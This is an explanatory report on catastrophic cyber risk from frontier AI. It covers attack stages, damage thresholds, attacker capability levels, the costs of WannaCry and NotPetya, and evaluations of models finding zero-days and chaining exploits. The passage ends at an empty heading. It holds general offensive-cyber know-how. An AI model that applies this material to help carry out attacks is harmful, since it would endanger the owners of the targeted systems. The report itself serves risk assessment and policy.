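# Catastrophic Cyber Risk from Frontier AI and the Role of Advanced Threat Actors

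## What is a catastrophic cyberattack, and who is able to carry one out?

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter, disrupt or damage computer systems without their owners' permission. Most do limited harm, but a few have cost billions of dollars. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, can now do some of the skilled work that such attacks require. In September 2026, the developer OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra, with suitable tools and access, could find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to use them "without a person guiding each step".

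A threat actor is any person, group or state that carries out or attempts cyberattacks. Threat actors range from a hobbyist with a few free days to a state service with thousands of staff, and AI will not help them all equally. We start with an ordinary attack to show where that help could matter.

### The stages of an attack

The defence company Lockheed Martin divides a typical cyberattack into seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponisation, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. Defenders use this sequence, called the attack chain, to decide where to intervene. Google DeepMind researchers use it to test AI models (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025, *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*).

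The gang starts with reconnaissance, scanning the company's internet-facing machines. It finds a server for remote staff that runs outdated software. That software has a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use. To use it, the gang needs an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw to gain access or control. Finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits take different skills, which matters when someone claims that an AI model "can hack". *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, by Halstead and Righetti (2026) of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), defines vulnerabilities, exploits and most of the other terms used below.

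The vendor of the server software learned of this flaw three months ago, which makes it an n-day, a vulnerability the vendor has known about for some number of days. The vendor released a patch, an update that removes the flaw, a month later, but the manufacturer has not installed it. Attackers who use n-days rely on the time vendors take to release a patch and the time users take to install it. The flaw would have been a zero-day if the vendor had not known about it, and even a careful manufacturer would have had no patch to install. Finding a zero-day can take specialists months, so a gang that already has a usable n-day has little reason to look for one.

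In the weaponisation stage, the gang joins its exploit to a payload, the part of the malicious software that produces the final effect, which here is encrypting files. In the delivery stage, it sends this package to the server; against another target, it might have emailed an attachment to an employee. The exploit then runs and gives the gang remote code execution, the ability to run its own programs on a machine without physical access to it. But the gang only has access to an account with few permissions, so it uses a second exploit to obtain administrator rights. Attackers often need to chain several exploits in this way.

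Next the gang installs software that keeps its access open and contacts a machine the gang controls to receive instructions, a step called command and control. The gang then moves from computer to computer inside the company's network until it reaches the file servers and the backups. MITRE ATT&CK, a more detailed catalogue of attackers' behaviour, lists this "lateral movement" as a separate tactic. Finally, the gang acts on its objective by copying the company's files, encrypting the originals and demanding money.

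Many attacks don't exploit a software flaw. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, listed 38 ways someone might steal the parameters of an advanced AI model, including guessing passwords, bribing employees, compromising a supplier and breaking into the building. Some of the equipment is cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

A worm is malicious software that spreads from system to system by itself, so its author does not have to break into each one separately. Some worms spread only when a victim opens an attachment, but others spread without any action by the victim, which lets a small team do damage far out of proportion to its size. NotPetya, a worm of this second kind, spread in 2017, and Halstead and Righetti believe it cost roughly $10 billion.

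Dividing an attack into stages also shows where AI would help attackers most. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger from frontier AI is that it reduces the time, labour and specialist knowledge needed for stages that weaker attackers have found difficult or impossible, and makes attacks easier to repeat on more targets. A model that drafts a better ransom note saves a gang an hour, while one that finds and exploits a zero-day could save it months, or let it attack a company that installs every patch on the day of release. The gang must still get through the remaining stages, and the defenders need to stop it at only one of them. A model's success at one stage in a test is therefore weak evidence about whole attacks, unless that stage was the one holding attackers back.

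### How much damage counts as catastrophic

Nobody has settled where "catastrophic" begins. Two of the most prominent definitions differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

The lower threshold comes from California's Senate Bill 53, a September 2025 law on the largest AI developers. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident (AGORA, 2025, *California SB 53 September 2025*). The higher threshold comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, which defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023), used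 the same dollar figure for "catastrophic" harm. The figure may change, because OpenAI began rewriting the policy in the summer of 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

The 2017 NotPetya attack cost $10 billion, which is ten times California's threshold and at most a tenth of OpenAI's. Someone who says that AI could soon enable a catastrophic cyberattack may mean another attack on the scale of NotPetya or one without precedent, and these two claims require very different evidence.

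The wording of the definitions matters as much as the figures. Halstead and Righetti summarise California's threshold as $1 billion of "economic harm", but the statute refers to damage to or loss of property. Much of the cost of a cyberattack comes from lost sales and idle staff, and a court might not count either. The law covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. A $20 billion attack in which a military unit directed a model through each step would seem to fall outside the definition, although the legislature's findings list AI-enabled hacking among the dangers that prompted the law.

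Both definitions include deaths, but most estimates of the risk leave them out because economic damage is easier to measure. Halstead and Righetti restrict their own analysis to economic damage (lost revenue, reduced consumption and repair costs) because they consider it more tractable and less dependent on classified information. They acknowledge that this excludes other harms. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had limited economic effects but possibly large geopolitical ones. In 2015 China obtained security-clearance data on millions of Americans from the US Office of Personnel Management, and it has also stolen designs for the F-35 fighter. A dollar figure for these thefts would miss the main harm, which would come in a later war or through the exposure of intelligence officers.

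These omissions affect which actors look most dangerous. Espionage and preparation for war are largely the work of states, so a ranking by economic damage will tend to understate the threat from states. California's single-incident rule, by contrast, understates the harm from crime. Ten thousand ransomware attacks that cost $1 million each add up to $10 billion, but each one is far below the threshold. If AI mainly leads to more medium-sized crimes, the total damage could be very large without any single event that counts as catastrophic under the law.

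### Five levels of attacker

The word "hacker" is too broad for comparing attackers, and AI developers have not agreed on a better alternative. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collects every description of attackers in the published safety policies of twelve developers. Amazon's policy refers to a "moderately skilled actor" with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber work, Google DeepMind's to "well-resourced state actors" and OpenAI's to "professional hackers". Five of the twelve policies do not describe who might carry out a cyberattack.

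The most useful common scale comes from RAND's study of model theft, which sorts operations into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and infrastructure behind them. Each level includes the capabilities of the levels below it. An actor's level is that of the most demanding operation it can mount, so a state capable of OC5 operations is an OC5 actor even when it sends a crude phishing email. The table gives the definitions as Halstead and Righetti restate them, with their estimate of how many such actors exist.

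| Level | People | Time | Budget for one operation | What they start with | Examples | Estimated number of actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the target | Hobbyist hackers | About 1 million |
| OC2 | One person broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure | Individual professional hackers | 10,000 to 100,000 |
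| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies | 100 to 1,000 |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, including human intelligence | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | North Korea, Iran | 10 to 50 |
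| OC5 | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | United States, China, Russia | About 5 |

"Advanced threat actors" are those at OC3 and above, meaning state services, state-backed teams and the best criminal groups. "Casual misuse" is harmful use of an AI model by people at OC1 and the lower end of OC2, who bring little skill, money or preparation.

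The counts in the last column are rough estimates from a small survey of cybersecurity experts and forecasters. Each round had 17 to 21 respondents, and Halstead and Righetti themselves call the counts uncertain. At OC2 and OC3, the top of the range is ten times the bottom. The survey also treats each state as one actor, so "about five" is a count of governments and doesn't measure how many teams they have or how many operations those teams could run at once. China counts once, although an FBI director has implied that it employs more than 175,000 hackers. American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 alone, according to a press report that RAND cites.

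Multiplying each level's maximum budget by its estimated number of actors gives a rough total of the resources at that level. The million hobbyists at OC1 have about $1 billion between them, the price of a single OC5 operation. OC2 and OC3 each total between $100 million and $1 billion, OC4 between $100 million and $500 million, and OC5 about $5 billion. These totals allow each actor one operation, and a million people with $1,000 each cannot pool their money to build what $1 billion builds. Still, the totals suggest that neither end of the table is easy to dismiss, since OC1 has large resources even though they are scattered, and OC5 has more, concentrated in a few actors.

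RAND calls the scale a simplification and describes its levels as points on a continuum. OC3 is especially mixed, since it includes disgruntled employees and terrorists as well as criminal gangs. The experts RAND consulted agreed fairly well about what OC1 to OC3 actors can do, but much less about OC4 and OC5. Several national security specialists told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Counts of public incidents therefore understate attacks by the strongest actors, and outsiders cannot check by how much.

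AI exposes a further weakness in a one-dimensional scale. The OC levels are based on the assumption that skill, money, staff and infrastructure rise together, but an AI model could supply one of these without the others. The AI company Magic's policy, included in Zhang's compilation, describes a malicious actor with the abilities of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million of computing power. This actor is one person, as at OC2, but has the budget of an OC3 group. Zhang would replace the single number with six separate attributes, including prior knowledge, infrastructure and time horizon. The OC levels are good enough for most purposes, provided that a hobbyist with an excellent model is not treated as equivalent to a criminal syndicate. The model may give him the same exploits as the syndicate, but he would still lack its servers, colleagues and experience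 of avoiding arrest.

### Three ways AI could raise the risk

Uplift is how much an AI model increases what an actor can do, or how fast or often the actor can do it. Rodriguez and colleagues divide the risks of AI in cyberattacks into capability uplift, throughput uplift and new risks from autonomous systems.

Capability uplift means that more people can carry out a given attack. For example, someone who could never have written an exploit for the manufacturer's server might get a working one from a model. That person moves up a level in the table, at least for that kind of attack. The lowest level has so many actors that uplift to even a small fraction of them matters. If one in a hundred OC1 actors gained the ability to carry out an attack that now requires an OC3 group, 10,000 more people could do it, compared with 100 to 1,000 groups today.

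Throughput uplift lets the same people carry out more attacks or work faster. The ransom gang already knew how to break into a manufacturer. With AI agents scanning for targets and writing exploits, it might attack forty firms in the time one used to take, or reach a vulnerable server days before it is patched. The damage grows even though nobody has moved up a level and no new kind of attack has appeared. States gain too, since even a service with thousands of skilled staff has more targets than they can work on.

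An autonomous system acts with little human direction, choosing each step based on what it finds during reconnaissance, exploitation and movement inside the network. Autonomy can produce the other two effects, because an operator who does not have to understand each step needs less skill and can run more attacks at once. It also creates a separate risk that the system will do something its operator never intended, such as spreading beyond the target. Autonomy is the only one of the three effects that California's definition of a catastrophic cyberattack covers.

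A single model can have all of these effects at once, and a test of one effect may reveal nothing about the others. For example, an expert who finishes the same task in half the time with a model's help has gained throughput uplift, but this doesn't show whether a novice could finish the task at all with that help.

### Many weak attackers or a few strong ones

AI developers have mostly planned for the risk that their models will help the least capable actors in the table. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, compared its members' policies and found that almost all their thresholds concern help to people with limited expertise. The policies generally do not cover highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, though the Forum acknowledges that these attackers may be capable of the greatest harm. The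 Forum does not settle how to weigh a small gain for many novices against a gain that lets one actor carry out a very large attack.

Those who worry most about weak attackers argue that states able to cause a catastrophe have existed for years and have mostly held back, because they fear retaliation, have interests to protect or pay some attention to international norms. A population of a million is bound to include people with no such restraints, but they have so far lacked the ability to cause a catastrophe. AI could give them that ability. On this view, strong attackers gain less from a model because they already employ people who can do what it does.

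The opposing argument is that advanced actors gain more from AI, because a catastrophic attack has to succeed at every stage. A model that writes exploits does not supply the infrastructure, the human agents, the legal cover or the years of access that some targets require. An advanced actor already has these, so it can turn any help from AI into finished operations, whereas an amateur with the same help gets stuck at the next stage. Eight of the 38 methods on RAND's list are probably out of reach for everyone below OC4. Advanced actors also choose more damaging targets and know how to hurt them.

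The number of hard steps between a weak attacker and a catastrophe seems to vary with the type of attack. Halstead and Righetti think that data-destroying worms involve essentially one, which is writing an exceptionally powerful exploit that spreads without any action by the victim. They see a much broader set of obstacles to espionage and attacks on critical infrastructure. Even for worms, the people they surveyed disagreed substantially about how capable the attackers in the middle of the table are and how willing states would be to release one.

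## How much damage have the worst cyberattacks done, and how much worse could one be?

The two most expensive cyberattacks on record are probably WannaCry and NotPetya, worms released in May and June 2017. Both used the same exploit, stolen from an American intelligence agency, and both could have done far more damage.

### Two worms and one stolen exploit

The US National Security Agency (NSA) developed the exploit, called EternalBlue. This took its analysts nearly a year, according to press reports, and Halstead and Righetti put the cost at $100,000 to $1 million. EternalBlue gave an attacker full control of a Windows computer without any action by the user. Halstead and Righetti call an exploit of this kind "elite" if it works on more than 10 million systems. The NSA used EternalBlue in secret for at least five years, until a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April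 2017. Microsoft released a patch before either worm appeared, but many organisations had not installed it.

North Korea released WannaCry about a month after the leak. The worm encrypted its victims' files and demanded a ransom. It infected about 230,000 systems in seven hours, with the number doubling roughly every 1.2 hours. Before encrypting anything, each copy checked for a web page at a gibberish address and stopped if it found one. A security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, registered the address for a small fee, which prevented encryption on most newly infected machines. Nobody outside the attacking team knows why it included this "kill switch". WannaCry also failed as extortion, because the attackers could not match payments to computers and very few victims paid.

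*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) describes how Russian military intelligence planted a backdoor in M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukrainian firms used for tax reporting, and used it to spread the NotPetya worm. Once inside a company, the worm used EternalBlue to infect unpatched machines. It could also enter patched machines by using Mimikatz, a tool that finds administrators' passwords in a computer's memory. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but the attackers wanted to paralyse Ukraine and had kept no means of decrypting the files.

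A Ukrainian official said that about 10% of the country's computers failed that day, half of them beyond repair. Halstead and Righetti infer about 660,000 infections worldwide, three-quarters of them in Ukraine, but they base this total on one anonymous expert's estimate.

The worm reached multinationals through their Ukrainian offices. At the Danish shipping company Maersk, it entered through a single computer that had M.E.Doc installed. Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs over ten days, while staff handled about 80% of the usual volume by hand. It nearly lost all its data, but one backup server in Ghana survived because a blackout had taken it offline shortly before the worm arrived. A case study by Columbia SIPA (2022) concluded from Maersk's experience that companies should divide their networks so that an intruder in one part cannot reach the rest, and have a robust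 plan for recovering data. The advertising group WPP, whose systems were not fully integrated, lost only about $15 million.

NotPetya had no kill switch, but its developers limited its reach by using EternalBlue only to spread within networks, whereas WannaCry also used it to spread between them.

### How to put a price on a worm

GovAI estimates that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. The NotPetya estimate is much better supported, because Crosignani and colleagues published a method that others can check.

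They began with eight listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia that had reported losses, from WPP's $15 million to $670 million at the drug maker Merck. These direct losses add up to $1.8 billion. Then they looked for damage further along the supply chain, at 233 customers and 320 suppliers of the eight. Suppose that one American maker of medical equipment ships with Maersk and a similar one ships with a rival line. The worm hits Maersk and misses the rival. If profits at the first firm fall relative to the second after June 2017, the worm is the likely reason. This is a difference-in-differences design, which in simplified form estimates

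profit ÷ assets = firm effect + peer-group effect in that year + β × (customer of a victim, after the attack)

where a peer group is firms of similar size in the same industry and country. The estimate of β was −0.013, a fall of 1.3 percentage points, or about a quarter of the median firm's ratio of profit to assets. Across all the affected customers, Crosignani and colleagues conservatively put the loss at $7.3 billion of profit, four times the direct damage. The loss fell on customers with few alternatives, and those with five or more suppliers in the victim's industry had no drop in profits. Suppliers to the eight firms suffered no significant loss, and neither did the customers' own customers.

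The $9.1 billion total is uncertain. The standard error on β is 0.006, almost half the size of the effect, so the data are consistent with anything from a trivial loss to customers to one nearly twice as large. Some of the loss was also offset because buyers turned to competitors or bought later. But the study leaves out governments, hospitals and Ukrainian firms, and Halstead and Righetti calculate that including them would raise the total to about $17 billion. They also made a separate estimate of $2.6 billion, starting from a Ukrainian minister's claim that NotPetya cost 0.5% of the country's GDP and scaling the cost per infection by national income. The estimate of "about $10 billion" therefore has a plausible range of $3 billion to perhaps $20 billion. A dollar total also understates the harm in Ukraine, where the same loss hurt people more because incomes were a tenth or less of those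 in other affected countries.

Halstead and Righetti's figure of $1 billion for WannaCry is closer to a guess. They scaled it up from a study of English hospitals that found losses of £6 million. The British health department's estimate was £92 million, fifteen times as much, so the total depends largely on which estimate is scaled up. They treat $4 billion as a ceiling. This assumes that each infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection, about $17,000, but WannaCry did less damage to each machine.

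Most published damage figures come with no explanation of how they were calculated. At a congressional hearing in 2003, estimates for the SoBig worm ranged from $500 million to $30 billion, and a widely used dataset lists it at $65 billion. Many of the early numbers came from mi2g, a security firm that kept its model secret and had an interest in publicity. Its data imply that damage from major attacks grew 46-fold between 1999 and 2003, while a survey by the FBI and the Computer Security Institute found 1.6-fold growth. Halstead and Righetti would not be surprised if pre-2005 figures were at least ten times too high.

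In 2026 the German industry association Bitkom put the country's annual losses from data theft, espionage and sabotage at €211 billion to €270.8 billion (Hinton, 2026, *German Cyber Attack Losses Now Come With A Range*). Bitkom gives a range because many more firms now suspect attacks they cannot prove. Even the lower figure would mean that Germany alone loses more than twenty times the total damage from NotPetya every year, so Bitkom's figures either measure something very different or are unreliable.

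Insurance claims are firmer evidence, but they are incomplete. Hinton reports in *Cyber Losses Run Up To 140 Times The Top Insurance Claims* (2026) that half of large companies' claims exceed about $283,000 and only the top 2.5% exceed $22 million. Cyberwrite, the source of the headline figure, compared those top claims with 26 well-documented incidents and found losses up to 140 times larger. The company sells loss models to insurers, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Well-documented incidents also tend to be the worst ones, which makes the ratio a poor guide to the typical attack.

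### What a worse version would have cost

Halstead and Righetti argue that modest changes to either worm, such as leaving out WannaCry's kill switch or letting NotPetya spread between networks, could have raised the damage to around $100 billion. They support the figure with three rough calculations and a set of scenarios that the insurance market Lloyd's of London published in 2019.

| Approach | Assumptions | Damage |
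|---|---|---|
| WannaCry without the kill switch | Infections keep doubling every 1.2 hours, at about $9,000 each | $21 billion after 4 more hours, $210 billion after 8, $3.9 trillion after 13 |
| NotPetya's effect on Ukraine's GDP, applied to the world | 0.5% of about $82 trillion | $408 billion |
| NotPetya's destruction of computers, applied to the world | 5% of 2 billion computers, at $500 each | $25 billion as published (the stated inputs give $50 billion) |
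| Lloyd's scenarios | Ransomware arrives by email and encrypts roughly 30 to 73 million computers | $85 billion to $193 billion |

None of these is strong evidence. Both Ukrainian percentages come from officials quoted in one news article, in which the head of the country's cyber police called such numbers "rather arbitrary calculations". The WannaCry row assumes that nobody disconnects any computers and that each new infection costs as much as the last. But defenders would react, and the worm would slow down as it ran out of targets. A company with a tenth of its computers down has often stopped work already, so losing the rest adds little damage. Halstead and Righetti raise these objections themselves, and they call their reason for doubting figures above $100 billion a "subjective guess". In its scenarios, Lloyd's is more careful about how far a worm spreads, but it does not fully explain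 how it estimated lost revenue or knock-on losses.

To cause $100 billion in damage, an attack would need about 6 million infections at NotPetya's cost of $17,000 per machine, or 38 million at the $2,600 that the Lloyd's scenarios imply. At its early pace, WannaCry would have reached those numbers in another six to nine hours. The ILOVEYOU worm of 2000 infected 50 million machines in ten days, so infections on this scale are plausible. The cost per machine is the weaker assumption, because it depends mostly on how long businesses stay shut, and nobody has seen millions of businesses try to recover at once.

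Some of the "modest changes" were easy, such as removing the kill switch. But making the worm effective against patched computers would have required a zero-day exploit as good as EternalBlue. The largest numbers in the WannaCry row depend on this harder change, because they assume that all 400 million computers running older versions of Windows were open to attack.

A worm today would face better defences. Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 users infected by WannaCry, and attackers now probably need a chain of three or four exploits to do what EternalBlue did alone. Halstead and Righetti therefore use a range of $10 billion to $150 billion for the damage from a successful modern worm. Even $150 billion is below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

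### Attacks on physical equipment

Sabotage of machinery has caused much smaller losses so far. Stuxnet, which the United States and its allies aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, stayed inactive until it detected the Siemens control systems used there. Outside analysts think it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, which Iran replaced. The operation cost an estimated $1 billion to $2 billion, including mock centrifuges for testing and extensive work by human agents. The malware and exploits accounted for only $3 million to $20 million of that, according to estimates that Halstead and Righetti collected, and took up to dozens of person-years to develop.

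The best-known civilian case is the attacks on Ukraine's electricity grid. Russian attackers spent at least six months inside the networks of regional power companies. In December 2015 they took over the operators' controls at three of them and opened circuit breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers. Engineers went to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. In December 2016 the attackers returned with malware built to command substation equipment directly, and blacked out part of Kyiv for roughly an hour.

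Both Ukrainian attacks took months to prepare and cut power for only a few hours. Recovery was quick because the equipment still worked and staff knew how to run it manually. Recovery would take much longer if an attack destroyed large transformers, and might also take much longer on a grid with fewer manual controls, but the Ukrainian cases are not evidence that anyone can cause such long outages on a national scale. These operations require a broad range of capabilities, which is one reason to associate them with states.

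### When everyone depends on the same system

An attacker can hurt thousands of organisations at once by releasing a worm or by disabling something they all use, such as a cloud provider or a payments network. Insurers call this accumulation, because one event produces claims from many customers.

A 2025 cyberattack stopped car production at Jaguar Land Rover for five weeks and cost about £1.9 billion ($2.58 billion), making it the costliest in British history, according to Uddagiri in *Introducing Moody’s RMS™ Cyber Solutions Version 10.0*. The same year, a software fault took part of Amazon's cloud offline for about 15 hours and disrupted thousands of companies. Uddagiri nonetheless counts no "true systemic event" in 2025. After a Microsoft 365 outage in 2026, the investment firm Euler ILS expected insured losses of $100 million to $1 billion, as Willard reports in *Microsoft 365 outage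 losses expected well-below cyber cat bond attachments* (2026). Total losses would be higher, since many firms are uninsured or can claim only part of their losses.

These events suggest that a day without a major provider is expensive but bearable. They are weaker evidence about an attack that wipes the provider's data and backups, because engineers recovering from an accident have intact systems to restart and no attacker working against them.

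The largest published figure comes from a scenario that Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies released in October 2023, in which a cyberattack brings down a major payments system and the world economy loses $3.5 trillion over five years. CIR Magazine's *Lloyd’s tool depicts systemic risk scenario born out of major cyber attack* describes an unprecedented and highly sophisticated attack on several financial organisations at once. Lloyd's *Counting the economic cost* includes recovery costs, disrupted supply chains, lower productivity and a fall in consumer confidence in the loss.

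The $3.5 trillion figure is a weighted average of three levels of severity, with losses ranging from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Because the average is so close to the low end, the worst case must carry less than a tenth of the weight. The calculation also assumes that the attack succeeds, so it estimates the size of the loss but not its likelihood. On the same basis, Lloyd's put the cost of a pandemic at $13.6 trillion in a 2024 scenario, about four times as much.

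Newer insurance industry work mostly avoids giving a headline loss figure. The insurers Beazley and Munich Re and the broker Gallagher Re have extended their shared model of extreme malware to cover losses at firms that depend on a victim (Moneycab, *Beazley, Gallagher Re und Munich Re erweitern Modell zur Bewertung von Cyberrisiken*). Users can supply their own assumptions. In the NotPetya study, most losses fell on the victims' customers, which is a good reason to model these losses. In September 2026, Swiss Re Institute, working with the London School of Economics, called "extreme cyber accumulation" a risk beyond what private insurers can carry (Hinton, *Swiss Re*, 2026). Insurers have a commercial interest in that conclusion because it supports the case for governments to share the cost.

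### How much comfort is there in the record?

The record of past cyberattacks gives some reason for calm. In 2025 John Halstead told Transformer, in *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, that damage from cyberattacks "just doesn't seem all that big in the grand scheme of things". He said that NotPetya may be the worst ever and that very large attacks more often cost hundreds of millions. In a later report, he and Righetti count two data-destroying worms that have cost $1 billion or more since 2009. They put the probability of another at about 13% a year and the expected loss on the order of $1 billion a year. Hurricanes and recessions routinely cost more. Attackers have had years of opportunity, and defences have improved since 2017. Mican, in *What recent cyber incidents really taught us about cyber catastrophe risk*, adds that attacks rarely spread from one group of organisations to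 thousands of others, and that most incidents that make headlines cause insurers only routine losses.

In the same Transformer article, the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz replied that nobody has used systems like today's AI models before, so "there isn't a database for it" and we may feel safer than we are. Even if technology did not change, the historical record would be a weak guide to extreme attacks. If a $100 billion attack had a 1% chance of happening each year, it would add $1 billion to the expected annual loss, about as much as the historical average, yet there would be an 84% chance of seeing no such attack in 17 years. The historical average also depends heavily on NotPetya. Without it, the average would be about nine-tenths lower, so an analyst who calculated it in early 2017, before that attack, would have badly underestimated the potential losses.

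This doesn't show that a $100 billion attack is likely. The same 17 years fit a chance of one in ten thousand just as well, so a sceptic can fairly ask for a reason to prefer the higher number beyond the shortness of the record. The near misses of 2017 are part of that reason. WannaCry stopped after seven hours because its creators had made an odd choice, and Maersk recovered its data because of a power cut in Ghana.

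Halstead and Righetti's 2026 report finds a "prima facie case" for AI companies to test whether their models can help write elite exploits and to consider mitigations if they can. The report keeps Halstead's modest base rate from past attacks. But that rate reflects a period when very few organisations could build an exploit like EternalBlue, and the report's concern, backed by a survey of experts and forecasters, is that AI could let many more do so. In 2025 Halstead also cited the "very high capability bar" that AI would have to clear, but in the 2026 report he and Righetti wrote that models' ability to develop exploits had "improved dramatically".

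## What can frontier models do in a cyberattack today?

With their safeguards switched off, the best models can find unknown flaws in widely used software, write working exploits for some of them, and take over a simulated company network without human help. The newest results are from December 2026 and cover OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. None of the simulated networks had staff watching for intruders, which is probably the biggest gap in the evidence.

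### Finding flaws and writing exploits

A program that crashes when it opens a damaged file has a flaw, but turning the crash into an exploit takes more work, because the exploit has to run reliably and get past the protections software makers have added.

ExploitBench tests only exploit writing. It gives the model a vulnerability and measures whether the model can develop a complete exploit for it, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100%.

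A perfect score on known vulnerabilities may partly reflect memory, because the model's training data could have included the same flaws, or even exploits for them. Because of this concern, OpenAI built a second set of 20 serious flaws made public more recently, in a collection dated June to August 2026. All of them are in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra managed to run its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and used far fewer tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). It also found two zero-days that were not part of the exercise and used them in one of its exploits. Finding these two flaws is better evidence of skill than the perfect score, since no published account of them existed for the model to remember.

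OpenAI also had experts test Astra against a browser and an operating system that had been hardened, or strengthened against attack. In the browser, Astra found previously unknown flaws and combined them into one exploit. When the browser opened a web file, the exploit escaped the sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the machine itself. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account complete control of the system.

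Building another WannaCry would still require what Halstead and Righetti call an "elite" exploit, which works remotely and without the victim's help. Astra's browser exploit required the browser to open a file, and its operating system exploit required an existing account on the machine. Neither would let a worm spread by itself, but each would be valuable to a spy or a criminal gang, and together they resemble what an attacker needs against a single well-chosen target.

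### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

Based on these tests, OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level of cyber capability. In August 2026, it had said only that it could not rule this out.

A model reaches the Critical level if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human help, it can find unknown flaws and write working exploits, at every level of severity, for many hardened critical systems in real use.
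- Given only a broad goal, it can devise new strategies for attacking hardened targets and carry them out from beginning to end.

OpenAI did not say which condition Astra met, but the plain-language description in its *Safety overview* (2026) is close to the first. The published examples are partial evidence that Astra met that condition. They show that Astra can break hardened software, but one browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" systems, and "expert-led" leaves some doubt about how much the experts steered the work. OpenAI presumably has more evidence than it has described, and it has good reasons not to publish details of flaws that vendors are still fixing.

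According to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's safety documentation for its November models puts GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol at the Critical level as well. Neither condition concerns damage, so a Critical model does not necessarily make a catastrophe likely.

### Results on real products

Irregular, a company that specialises in testing the hacking abilities of AI models, ran three further sets of tests on Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes work done with OpenAI, so it is not a fully independent check.

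FrontierCyber is the most informative of the three. Each of its 226 challenges sets the model a goal against current, off-the-shelf software or hardware. The targets have no planted flaws or prepared routes in, so the model may have to discover a zero-day or work out how to exploit a known flaw in a realistic setup. CyScenarioBench tests longer operations in which the model must plan, adapt and recover from its own mistakes. The "Atomic" challenges each test one narrow skill.

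| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all challenges | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic, network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic, vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
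| Atomic, evasion | 51% | 52% |

Astra more than doubled its predecessor's total on real products, and it succeeded at least once in nine of the ten CyScenarioBench scenarios. But it still failed most of the Medium and Hard challenges and all of the Elite ones. ("Elite" is Irregular's name for its hardest grade and is unrelated to GovAI's term.) The grades are predictions of difficulty, and they don't seem very accurate for AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on Easy and Hard challenges, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. So we don't read much into the exact percentages within each grade.

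The table also shows that real products are much harder to attack than exercises. Astra had a perfect average on isolated tasks in vulnerability research and exploitation, but met only 38% of the goals set against actual software and devices. FrontierCyber gives a single mark for the whole job, so when Astra fails, we cannot tell from the score whether it missed the flaw or found one and could not exploit it.

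An exploitable flaw is not always enough for a useful attack, so a count of zero-days is not very informative without a description of what each one allows. Irregular's three published case studies illustrate this. The most worrying is a flaw Astra found in a widely used database system, which let it run commands on the server with the same permissions as the database program. The flaw was present in the latest release, and an attacker would need only network access to a vulnerable server. Astra also found a flaw in a common browser and used it to run code, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox for the test. Against an ordinary browser, an attacker would have needed a second exploit to escape the sandbox. The third case was a real but fairly modest zero-day on an up-to-date mobile device, where an app with permission to read text messages could also alter or delete them.

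Irregular concluded that Astra could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems" but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. OpenAI's experts reported success against a hardened browser and operating system. These statements may both be true, because "hardened" has no standard meaning, Irregular does not identify its hardest targets, and OpenAI's experts may have given Astra more time or better tools. The fair reading for now is that Astra can break some well-protected systems, but that nobody outside the companies can tell what share.

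### Attacks on whole networks

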